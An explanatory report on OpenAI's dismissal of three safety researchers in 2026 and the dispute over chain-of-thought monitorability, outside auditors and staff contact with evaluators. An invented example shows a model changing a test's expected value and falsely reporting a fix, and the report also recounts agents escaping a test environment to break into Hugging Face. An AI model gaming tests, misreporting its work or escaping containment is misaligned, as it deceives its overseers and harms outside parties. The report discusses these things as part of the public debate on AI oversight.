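# OpenAI's response to the October 2026 letter from three fired safety researchers

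## The firings and what the letter asked for

On 1 October 2026, it became public that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, protect open discussion of safety, and fulfill its September promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. An OpenAI research manager replied in an internal note that he agreed on the importance of checking a model's reasoning, but the company stood by the firings.

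### Reading a model's reasoning

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. When a current model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out some working, called its chain of thought, before it answers or takes an action such as running a command or editing a file. In the chain of thought, it tries an approach, checks the result, drops the approach and tries another. Users tend to see only the answer or a short summary of the working, but the company that runs the model can keep the whole text and have a monitor, either a person or a second model, read it.

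Suppose a firm asks a model to repair a payroll program that keeps failing one of its automatic tests. An invented chain of thought might run like this:

> The test expects 412.50 and the program returns 410.00. I have tried two fixes and neither works. I have permission to edit the test file. If I change the expected figure to 410.00, the test will pass. I'll do that and report that I fixed the rounding error.

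The model then tells the firm that it has fixed the rounding error and that all tests pass. A monitor who sees only that message has no reason to doubt it. The edit might look suspicious, but it is ambiguous on its own because programmers sometimes correct faulty tests. The chain of thought resolves the ambiguity because it contains the model's reason for the edit. It also comes before the edit, so the monitor has a chance to step in.

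Monitorability is the degree to which a person or another model can tell from a model's chain of thought what that model is doing and why. The payroll model could make the same dishonest edit after writing only "updating the file", or after writing a respectable reason that played no part in the choice. It could also do more of its work in internal calculations that never appear as words. In each case the model behaves just as badly, but the monitor learns less. Low monitorability is therefore the loss of one way of noticing misbehaviour, rather than misbehaviour itself.

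All three researchers had long been interested in this. Before joining OpenAI, they started a position paper with colleagues across the industry, *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, and two of them were its lead authors. The opportunity is fragile because readable working is largely a by-product of how companies build and train today's models, and a change in the training or the network's design can unintentionally erode it. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", as US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

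### Outside evaluation

The other idea behind the letter is outside evaluation, in which people who do not work for an AI company test its models or investigate incidents in which a model did something it should not have. METR, an independent nonprofit, does this work, as does Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found.

Such an evaluator's findings depend heavily on access. With only the public product, an evaluator can learn roughly what a determined customer could. With logs and chains of thought, it can reconstruct an incident. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access to internal systems and staff, can also ask about things that nobody thought to hand over. But the company under examination generally sets the terms. Blumenthal wants Congress to make independent audits mandatory through a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Without such a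 law, an evaluator's access depends on the company's goodwill and public promises, which is why the three researchers cared so much about one such promise.

### From July to October 2026

The events that led to the letter began when AI agents that OpenAI was testing (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

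The main dates after that are these:

- 1 September: The Information, a technology news outlet, published an article on the technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. The three researchers deny having leaked the material, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
- 3 September: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.
- 9 September: Blumenthal asked Altman why OpenAI had released a less monitorable model weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and whether it had restricted the outside investigation.
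- 12 September: Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
- 1 October: The Wall Street Journal reported the firings. OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals" and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three maintain that they acted within the company's working norms.
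- 8 October: Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, which they had already sent to OpenAI.
- 9 October: OpenAI defended the firings in a post on X.

In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Aschenbrenner later said that the company let him go after he shared a safety document with outside researchers. So the difference between consulting outsiders and leaking to them had been disputed at OpenAI before. The distinction mattered more in 2026, because the company had just brought in outsiders to investigate its own agents, and some employees had the job of talking to those outsiders.

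### Who the three researchers were

Korbak had worked most closely on the letter's two technical subjects. He did his doctorate on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models, worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company, and then joined OpenAI to study chain-of-thought monitorability. At OpenAI, he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. He was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

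Balesni joined Apollo Research as a founding member in 2023 and studied misalignment there, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. He was among the first people to notice that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Korbak and colleagues, he also oversaw an effort to get several AI companies to commit to preventing a loss of monitorability.

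Wang's work was closer to policy. She interned at OpenAI in 2019 and later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help lead its work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Korbak and colleagues also credit her with the term "pacing", which became popular in the summer of 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. The signers asked for tools that would help the world control the speed of AI development, and they singled out the danger of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to slow down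 later, with a third party's support.

All three spoke publicly about their concerns. On 10 September Balesni posted on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about the speed of the move towards AI systems that improve themselves. The Straits Times reported these posts alongside the firings. The posts do not establish why the three were fired, and OpenAI denies that speaking out was a factor. They are fair examples of the kind of speech that the three later asked the company to protect.

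### Whom the letter addressed

The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they chose these bodies because each holds "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

News reports described the recipients more loosely. ABC News wrote of OpenAI's "various safety oversight groups", and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) said the letter had gone to the company's leadership. The board of directors is not among the addressees, but one addressee, the Safety and Security Committee, has a public mandate to make recommendations to the board on critical safety and security decisions. Blumenthal pointed this out when he asked OpenAI whether the board or the company had ever rejected any of those recommendations. The mandate allows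 the committee to press for a change of course but does not by itself give it the power to order one.

### The three recommendations

The researchers did not ask for their jobs back. What Korbak and colleagues called their "parting recommendations" come to the following:

1. OpenAI must keep its public commitments of September to embed third-party safety auditors within the organisation, and should not use the firings as "a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships".
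2. OpenAI must "preserve the monitorability of frontier models", which are the most advanced ones. For as long as safety depends on being able to monitor the models, neither OpenAI nor its competitors at the frontier should go ahead with "developments that further decrease monitorability".
3. OpenAI must keep up "an open and transparent culture of dialogue", in which its safety researchers can talk freely with outside safety organisations. It should publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and it should set out clearly how they may work with external groups.

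Of these, the request about auditors is the easiest to check, because Altman had already set employee-like access as the standard. The researchers feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, or would keep outside auditors but give them "much more limited access and scope". Keeping auditors would therefore not be enough to satisfy them. It would also matter which systems the auditors could open, which employees they could question, and how long they could stay.

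The request about monitorability combines a statement of values, that monitorability matters and OpenAI should preserve it, with a limit on development that could require the company to give something up. If OpenAI's engineers found a new design that made a model noticeably better at long tasks but moved part of its reasoning out of readable text, the researchers' rule would bar OpenAI from using that design until it had some other way of making the model safe. The rule is meant to stop a manager who sincerely believes readable reasoning is important from deciding that this particular gain is worth a little less of it.

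This limit is narrower than a general pause. OpenAI could keep training larger and more capable models, provided their reasoning stayed as easy to monitor as before. The word "further" also seems to set the starting point at the models of October 2026, after the decline the researchers were complaining about, so the request doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw Astra. The limit would also lapse if companies found a dependable substitute for reading the chain of thought. But the letter contains no measure of monitorability, no threshold for what counts as a decrease, and no indication of who would judge. Those are serious gaps in a rule that a company is supposed to follow under commercial pressure. Two teams could test the same model on different tasks and disagree about whether its monitorability had fallen.

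Competition makes the limit harder to accept, because a company that holds back alone may lose ground to one that does not. The researchers knew this, and they addressed the rule to "other frontier companies" as well as to OpenAI. They also called for coordination across the industry, which Balesni had been working on, and quoted OpenAI's own leadership. The "Jakub" of their letter is Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him calling the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd". According to the researchers, Pachocki had publicly described chain-of-thought monitorability as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and had spoken of wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". Senior people at OpenAI had therefore endorsed the value before the letter was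 written. The researchers added the demand that the company turn down developments that conflict with it.

Their request about open dialogue also has two parts, a public assurance and a set of rules, and OpenAI could provide one without the other. With only an assurance, employees would have to guess which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had already had that effect on people who remained. Rules alone could be clear but very restrictive, such as a ban on any contact with METR without written approval from the legal department. The researchers wanted rules that still allowed what they called "high-bandwidth" work with outside experts, meaning frequent and detailed exchanges. They asked OpenAI to share their letter widely among its staff to start a discussion about this.

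## What OpenAI said in its internal note and public statements

OpenAI gave its reason for the firings a week before the letter came out. It then answered the letter twice, first in a note to staff and then in a post on X, and made further comments to Fortune. It agreed with much of what the researchers wanted but said very little about their actions. The researchers' most demanding request was that OpenAI hold back designs that would make its models harder to monitor, and it did not promise this in any of the reported replies.

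### The statement of 1 October

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work", Forlini reported. It did not say what the information was or what they had done with it.

A more specific accusation appeared the same day. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, wrote that the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, a detail that came from people who had talked to The Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) attributed to OpenAI only the broader charge that the three had violated protocols for sensitive information. The difference is important because mishandling a document can mean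 opening it without permission, keeping a copy in the wrong place, or sending it to someone who should not have it. Only an accusation of sending material to an outside evaluator would bear directly on the researchers' request for open contact with groups such as METR.

A week later, the French news agency AFP attributed the more specific accusation to OpenAI itself. AFP reported in *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l'appellent à ne pas créer d'IA au raisonnement illisible* (2026) that the company accused the three of sharing sensitive information without following procedures, including with an outside evaluation group. But OpenAI did not link the firings to anyone's communication with METR in its comments to Fortune a day later. The company may have told some reporters more than others, or AFP may have included the Journal's reporting in its summary of OpenAI's position.

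### The internal note

AFP described the internal note in the same story, published early on 8 October, a day after The Wall Street Journal revealed the letter. OpenAI staff had also seen other colleagues leave in protest. AFP reported that David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI the previous week, complaining of an inadequate risk culture. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "playing with our lives".

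In a message to staff, the manager expressed full agreement ("tout à fait d'accord") with the researchers' recommendations. The manager also said that being able to check, step by step, how models reach a decision was "de la plus haute importance" (of the highest importance), and added, in translation, "We do not fire employees because they express concerns." The extract that AFP saw does not mention the misconduct that OpenAI alleges.

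Little can be concluded from that last gap. The manager may have addressed the allegations elsewhere in the note, and employers often avoid discussing former employees' conduct with current staff, for legal reasons or out of decency. Because of the gap, though, the publicly reported parts of the note add no evidence for the company's account of the firings.

The extent of the manager's agreement is less clear, because AFP quoted only the words "tout à fait d'accord". The phrase "their recommendations" was AFP's own, and the only detail it then gave was about checking models' decisions. AFP's account of the letter also focused on readable reasoning and left out the request about auditors. The manager could have endorsed everything the researchers recommended, or only the general point that monitorability matters.

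On the generous interpretation, the research manager fully agreed with all of the researchers' recommendations, including the limit on "developments that further decrease monitorability". That would be a considerable concession. If the manager wrote this in the full note, OpenAI's staff have a written endorsement of the rule the three wanted. The quoted words don't express that much agreement, though, and a manager's agreement with a rule does not by itself make it company policy.

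The source has other weaknesses:

- AFP received only part of the note and does not say who supplied it. An employee who wanted to hold OpenAI to its word might pick out different lines from those a press officer would choose.
- AFP does not name the author. Its phrase, "un responsable de la recherche", could describe the manager of one team or someone in charge of a whole research division. A team manager can offer an opinion about a risky design, while a head of research can probably stop it.
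- The quotations are in French. The manager presumably wrote to OpenAI's staff in English, so an English version of AFP's quotations is a translation of a translation. "De la plus haute importance" might have begun as "paramount", "of the utmost importance" or something a little weaker. The phrase about checking step by step stands outside AFP's quotation marks, and may not reproduce the manager's wording at all.

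Fortune also reported that OpenAI had responded to the letter with both an internal memo and a public statement. The memo is probably the document AFP saw, since both outlets describe an internal message answering the same letter and their stories appeared a day apart. But OpenAI could have sent staff more than one message that week, so it is safest to treat AFP's quotations as evidence only of what one unnamed manager wrote.

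### The post of 9 October

OpenAI stood by its decision in a public reply on Friday 9 October, posted from its newsroom account on X. According to CBS News, the company now named the three researchers and said that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), in The News International, quotes the company as saying that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".

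OpenAI's accusation rests mainly on the word "beyond." In their letter, the three had described the conduct they believed was at issue, including Korbak's dealings with METR and an executive's email that Wang said she had opened by accident. With "beyond," OpenAI told readers that this account left out something serious. It did not say what, so outsiders cannot check the claim and the three have no specific charge to answer in public. The claim may still be true, and a company that had found a real breach, involving security or a colleague's private messages, might have good reasons to withhold the details.

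The word "clear" also mattered because Korbak and colleagues had written that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and had asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That request is much weaker if the policies were already clear, but if they were not, OpenAI had fired people for breaking rules it was still developing. OpenAI could have supported its position by publishing the relevant rules with any sensitive parts removed, but none of the reports of its post mention that it did so.

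The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to an Associated Press story also carried by ABC News. The News International reported that OpenAI called critical debate about safety essential and said it encourages it. The manager had already told staff something similar.

OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability in frontier models requires a commitment from the whole industry. It pointed to its continuing investment in monitorability, its publications and its open-source evals, which are tests that other developers can run on their own models.

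On outside auditors, OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with third-party assessors and would give details soon. The Quebec news site Noovo Info came closest to reporting that the company welcomed them. Its article *OpenAI assure que les trois chercheurs n'ont pas été licenciés pour avoir sonné l'alarme* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its commitment to "accueillir" (welcome or host) outside observers within the company. The verb is the site's own, but it quoted OpenAI on the timetable for an announcement, "dans les prochaines semaines" (in the coming weeks). The reports therefore support the claim that OpenAI said it would take in outside observers, but they do not establish that it used the words "we welcome external evaluations".

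### What OpenAI told Fortune

OpenAI described the firings slightly differently to Fortune, saying it had found a "pattern of misconduct" by the three employees, as Forlini put it, with a number of violations of its policies for handling information. A pattern suggests repeated acts, but OpenAI did not say whether each employee had broken the rules several times or whether the pattern appeared only when it considered the three cases together.

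OpenAI also did not say whether the firings were linked to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company told him in person that he was fired because of the way he communicated with METR. Between 1 and 9 October, OpenAI described the conduct in more serious terms, moving from mishandled information to a significant breach and a pattern of misconduct, but the public learned almost nothing more about the conduct itself.

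### The recommendations and the replies

Here are the researchers' three recommendations beside OpenAI's replies, as news outlets reported them from the internal note and the post on X.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI agreed to | What it left unanswered | What it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed outside safety auditors, as promised in September | It would take in outside observers and was finalising contracts | Whether their access would be ongoing and employee-like, and whether METR would be among them | Nothing |
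| Preserve monitorability and do not go ahead with developments that reduce it further | Monitorability is highly important, and preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment | Whether OpenAI would give up a design because it was less monitorable | Nothing explicitly |
| Protect open dialogue and set out how staff may work with outside safety groups | Safety debate is essential, and OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns | What staff may share with outside groups, and whose approval they need | Nothing explicitly, though it rejected the suggestion that it had fired the three for speaking out |

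The table does not include OpenAI's refusal to reconsider the firings because the researchers had not asked for their jobs back. The lack of such a request also made it easier for OpenAI to agree with them, since it could defend the dismissals and endorse the recommendations in the same post without contradicting itself.

The reply about auditors was the most concrete, since it is possible to check whether a contract exists, but it left the terms of access for later. OpenAI answered part of this on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among the company's first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

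OpenAI's assurance about speech covers raising a concern, but it doesn't specify what evidence an employee may share to support one. For example, an employee who believes a new model is hiding its mistakes might tell METR and attach a log of the model's reasoning to make the concern credible. OpenAI could fire the employee for sending the log and still say, accurately in its own view, that it had not fired anyone for raising a concern.

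This is why the researchers had asked for rules as well as reassurance. Safety concerns about a particular model usually depend on internal material, and outside experts can do little if they are told only that someone is worried. A workable rule might let a named group of staff send redacted logs to a contracted evaluator, and require approval to share anything about unreleased designs. OpenAI's reference to clear policies implies that it may have had such rules internally, but it did not explain in its public replies what they allowed.

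### Why agreement is not yet a commitment

The reply about monitorability needs the most care, because the manager's words sound so strong. People in companies seldom use "of the highest importance" to mean that something comes before everything else. A manager may say it of security, reliability and customer trust in the same month, and then have to choose between them when they conflict.

A preference of this kind can give way gradually even if everyone is sincere. In an invented example, a monitor reading a model's chain of thought catches 95 of every 100 attempts to cheat on a task. A new training method makes the next model much better at programming, but the monitor now catches only 91. The company's managers dislike the loss but decide the gain is worth it, perhaps because they can add a second safeguard. If they make the same choice at each of the next five releases, losing four more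 catches each time, the monitor ends up catching 71. They have then given up about a quarter of the monitor's original catches without ever deciding to accept a loss that large.

The researchers' limit would stop this at the first step. It would also block some new models that might have been safer in other respects or helped with safety research. A manager can reasonably prefer case-by-case judgement, but a manager who does so does not fully agree with the researchers.

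OpenAI's agreement would work as a commitment only if the company specified which step it will not take and how anyone could tell if it had taken it. OpenAI could, for example, have promised not to release a model that scored lower than its predecessor on a fixed set of monitorability tests. The researchers had not proposed a measure, but the company was already publishing its own tests and cited them in its reply. Such tests would be imperfect, since a model could do well on them and still be hard to monitor in real use, but outsiders could at least have compared the results from one release to the next.

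The reference to an industry-wide commitment is also unclear. It could mean that OpenAI will preserve monitorability and wants its competitors to do the same, or that OpenAI will accept limits only once its competitors do. Under the second reading, part of OpenAI's safety policy would depend on its least willing rival, because one holdout would release everyone. Holdouts are easy to imagine. In its story about the letter, AFP noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a slowdown in AI development, although he might accept a limit on unreadable designs, which is a much narrower request. Korbak and colleagues had also supported coordination, but they did not make OpenAI's restraint conditional on it.

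### The charitable reading

OpenAI arguably deserves more credit than this. The manager wrote to anxious colleagues within about a day of the letter appearing in the press. An engineering rule that could cancel expensive projects takes longer to draft, and the manager might not have had the authority to announce one on the spot. "I fully agree" may have been an honest first answer from someone who meant to work out the details later, and the unreported part of the note may contain some of them.

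The worry about competitors also has some merit. If OpenAI dropped an efficient but unreadable design and a less careful company adopted it, customers might move to that company's models. That would leave fewer monitorable systems in use and reduce OpenAI's influence over other companies' models, even though its own would still be readable.

OpenAI had also been spending money and staff time on the problem before the letter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a large increase for a company that always wants more computing power. In September, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company was trying to find the cause of the decline in readable reasoning because it wanted to reverse the trend, Noovo Info reported. OpenAI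 would have less reason to investigate why monitorability was falling if it privately regarded it as expendable.

These facts make it more likely that the manager and the company meant what they said. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when a better model was also less readable. OpenAI could spend money on monitors and still build models that are harder to monitor. The spending might even make that choice feel safer, because the monitors would still be running, though with less information to work with. Brown's remark concerned a decline that OpenAI said it did not fully understand. The researchers' limit would have mattered most where the company understood the loss of readability in advance and had to decide whether to accept it.

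OpenAI later moved some way towards such a rule. By 1 December it had proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before going past each limit, according to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to hold back alone than anything in its October replies. OpenAI wants the first shared check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

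## Conflicting accounts of why the researchers were fired

The reason OpenAI fired the three researchers helps in judging whether its later agreement with them was sincere. If it fired them for the kind of work they later asked it to protect, it had punished a practice it then endorsed. If it fired them for breaking sensible secrecy rules, the firings are little evidence of how sincere it was. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell why it fired them.

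The researchers acknowledge that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material with people outside OpenAI, and that Wang opened a sensitive email through an executive's account. They and OpenAI disagree about whether the company's rules at the time allowed these actions, and about whether the researchers did anything else that they have not described.

### Tomek Korbak and METR

Korbak says that OpenAI called him into a meeting with its head of safety, where he learned that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. In a post that Forlini quoted, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". ABC News reported that he got no further details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

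That reply is only partly convincing, because "the way" he communicated could refer to what he disclosed, which app he used, or whether he answered a question before someone had approved the answer. An employee whose job is to talk to an investigator can still hand over a document that the investigator isn't allowed to see. Korbak and colleagues addressed the issue more directly in their letter, writing that he had made every effort to follow the policies "as they then stood", and that an investigation this sensitive needed close communication to build trust. Investigators who get only vetted answers will wonder what the vetting removed, so a frank technical contact was useful to METR. But someone who relied on old norms while the company was still writing new policies could have broken a new policy in good faith.

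OpenAI has not confirmed Korbak's account, and in its comments to Fortune it did not say whether the firings were linked to METR. A company that expects a lawsuit may refuse to discuss individual cases whether or not the employee is telling the truth, so OpenAI's silence on this point is weak evidence for either side.

### Jasmine Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so, and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox combined messages from both accounts without showing which account each one was for. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to fix the problem.

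OpenAI came closest to public confirmation in a statement to The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" fits Wang's case, though OpenAI did not apply the word to her specifically.

If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI fired her for a mistake that its IT department had made possible and that she promptly reported. That would be harsh and unwise, because the next employee who opens the wrong message may not report it. Either OpenAI applied a very strict standard or it believes she did something more, such as opening other messages or passing on what she had read. Its claim of a breach "beyond" what the letter described suggests she did more, but does not establish it.

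Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Nothing in her account of her own case involves a safety concern or an outside group, so it doesn't support this warning unless the email was a pretext. She may well believe it was. Forlini quoted her as saying that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

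### Mikita Balesni and the talks between companies

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni discussed his work on a joint commitment to monitorability with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

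This work would be hard to do without touching on secrets. Companies that want to rule out unmonitorable designs first have to agree on what makes a design unmonitorable, such as how much of its reasoning happens outside readable text. Someone who explains why the definition needs a particular clause may reveal what OpenAI is building, even if they leave out every name and number.

Reports differ on what information was involved. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, possibly the computer systems that run its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Model designs would be much closer to Balesni's subject. OpenAI has not publicly said which description is right, or which of the three it suspects.

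Balesni's defence also depends on what his superiors approved. Board members could have supported an agreement between companies without approving each document he sent to outsiders. The letter says he removed the sensitive details but does not mention anyone else checking the result. If he alone decided what was sensitive, he and OpenAI could disagree about a document without either being dishonest.

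He wrote on X that he believes OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", ABC News reported. This deserves less weight than his report of what the company told him, because he was present when OpenAI gave its reason but can only infer its real motive, especially in the other two cases.

### The Signal chats

The Wall Street Journal published a more specific account on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that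 its use was not the only reason for the firings. The headline of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) goes further and presents the chats as the cause.

Disappearing messages look suspicious in a leak investigation, but people also use them for innocent reasons. They keep a phone thief from reading old messages, and some people who handle confidential material turn the setting on by habit. Once the messages are gone, both OpenAI and the researchers may be unable to prove whether a secret left the company. OpenAI might have decided that it did not need such proof. An employer can lose trust in people who discuss its work where it cannot keep a record, and it could naturally describe that as a "breach of trust."

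Much of Greenblatt's published research comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let in alongside METR for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. Messages about that visit would have been close to authorised contact, unlike messages about an unreleased model's design. EconoTimes does not report what the chats were about.

Korbak and colleagues did not mention Signal or Greenblatt in their letter two weeks earlier, which somewhat supports OpenAI's statement that the letter left things out. But the researchers were responding to the reasons they say OpenAI had given them, and they say those reasons did not include a messaging app.

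Free Press Journal also noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may help explain why the company asked to see personal phones, though it is not evidence against the three researchers. Managers who think someone has been listening to their meetings are likely to be suspicious of private chats with outsiders and may overreact to them.

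### The leak and the board-level memo

The researchers denied giving The Information the material for its September article on Astra, and wrote that they did not know who had. They also argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on limits across companies. This is plausible, since a rival is less likely to talk frankly about its designs if the last such conversation seems to have reached the press. The argument isn't conclusive, because someone worried about unreadable models might also want the public to know about them. OpenAI did not accuse the three of this leak in the statements that news outlets quoted.

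Korbak and colleagues were less direct about the memo. They referred to rumours about "a shared board-level memo", called the allegation "a mistaken assumption", and said that nobody had raised it with them. They did not explain what the memo or the assumption was, or say whether any of them had seen the memo. If it was part of OpenAI's case, it is odd that nobody raised it with them during a "thorough investigation". It may equally have been office gossip that played no part in the decision.

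### How far to trust either side

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. The researchers want to protect their reputations and may want to preserve a legal claim, while OpenAI wants to deter leaks without appearing to punish safety work. The three researchers also wrote their letter together, so it is not three independent accounts. For example, Wang probably could not have known everything that Korbak had sent to METR.

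Still, the researchers took a risk by being specific. Wang says she asked IT to remove her access, and OpenAI has the records to contradict her if she did not. OpenAI's account is so general that almost nothing could disprove it. This difference makes the researchers more credible on the details they gave, but it does not rule out conduct that they left out. OpenAI may also have good reasons for withholding details, so its vagueness does not show that its case is weak.

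A few records would settle most of the dispute:

- OpenAI's rules on sensitive information from July to September 2026, with the date of each change. These would show whether a clear rule existed when Korbak and Balesni acted.
- Korbak's messages to METR, read beside the confidentiality terms between METR and OpenAI. METR should have its own copies of any that did not disappear.
- Wang's requests to the IT department, and a log of which messages she opened and when.
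- The documents that Balesni shared, before and after he edited them, and his managers' replies when he checked in.
- The investigation's findings about each person separately, since a "pattern" across three people could conceal a weak case against one of them.

OpenAI holds nearly all of this and could release parts of it with the researchers' consent, or a court could order it to. Nolan reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the firings, but the subpoena was part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. That inquiry might cover some of the correspondence with METR but is unlikely to cover who opened whose email.

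Contact with outsiders was probably one of the reasons OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni. Both say so, and the Journal's reporting is consistent with their accounts. It is still unclear whether that contact broke a rule they could reasonably have known about.

### Whether the firings silenced others

Korbak and colleagues also claimed that the firings had frightened the people who remained. They wrote that if behaviour "considered normal last month" could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. The firings could have had this effect even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. An employee who hears only that some safety researchers mishandled sensitive information cannot tell whether they copied a secret design or talked too freely with METR, so the easiest way to stay safe is to stop talking to outsiders.

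The research manager's assurance that OpenAI does not fire people for expressing concerns does not remove that uncertainty, but some evidence supports the claim. Korbak and Balesni both publicly criticised OpenAI or its industry in September, and neither says that OpenAI cited those posts as a reason for firing him. Staff may therefore have felt fairly safe voicing opinions but grown more nervous about sharing information.

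There is little direct evidence of how staff reacted. Forlini reported continued controversy inside OpenAI after the dismissals, so employees were still discussing them among themselves. The manager's note also suggests that someone in management thought staff needed reassurance. But the main witnesses to the fear are the three fired researchers, who were no longer there to see how staff reacted. A fall in the number of safety concerns that employees raise, or in their contact with outside groups, would be better evidence, but mostly only OpenAI could measure either.

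David Robinson's resignation is weaker evidence about why the researchers were fired than its timing suggests. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His essay in The Atlantic appeared on 3 October, two days after the firings became public. He argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted him as writing that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

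Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch covered the resignation but reported no connection with the three dismissals. Robinson complained about the pace of launches, and he may have finished most of the essay before the firings. He supports the broader view that something was wrong with OpenAI's safety culture, but he is not an example of an employee whom the firings silenced or drove out.

### The whistleblower argument

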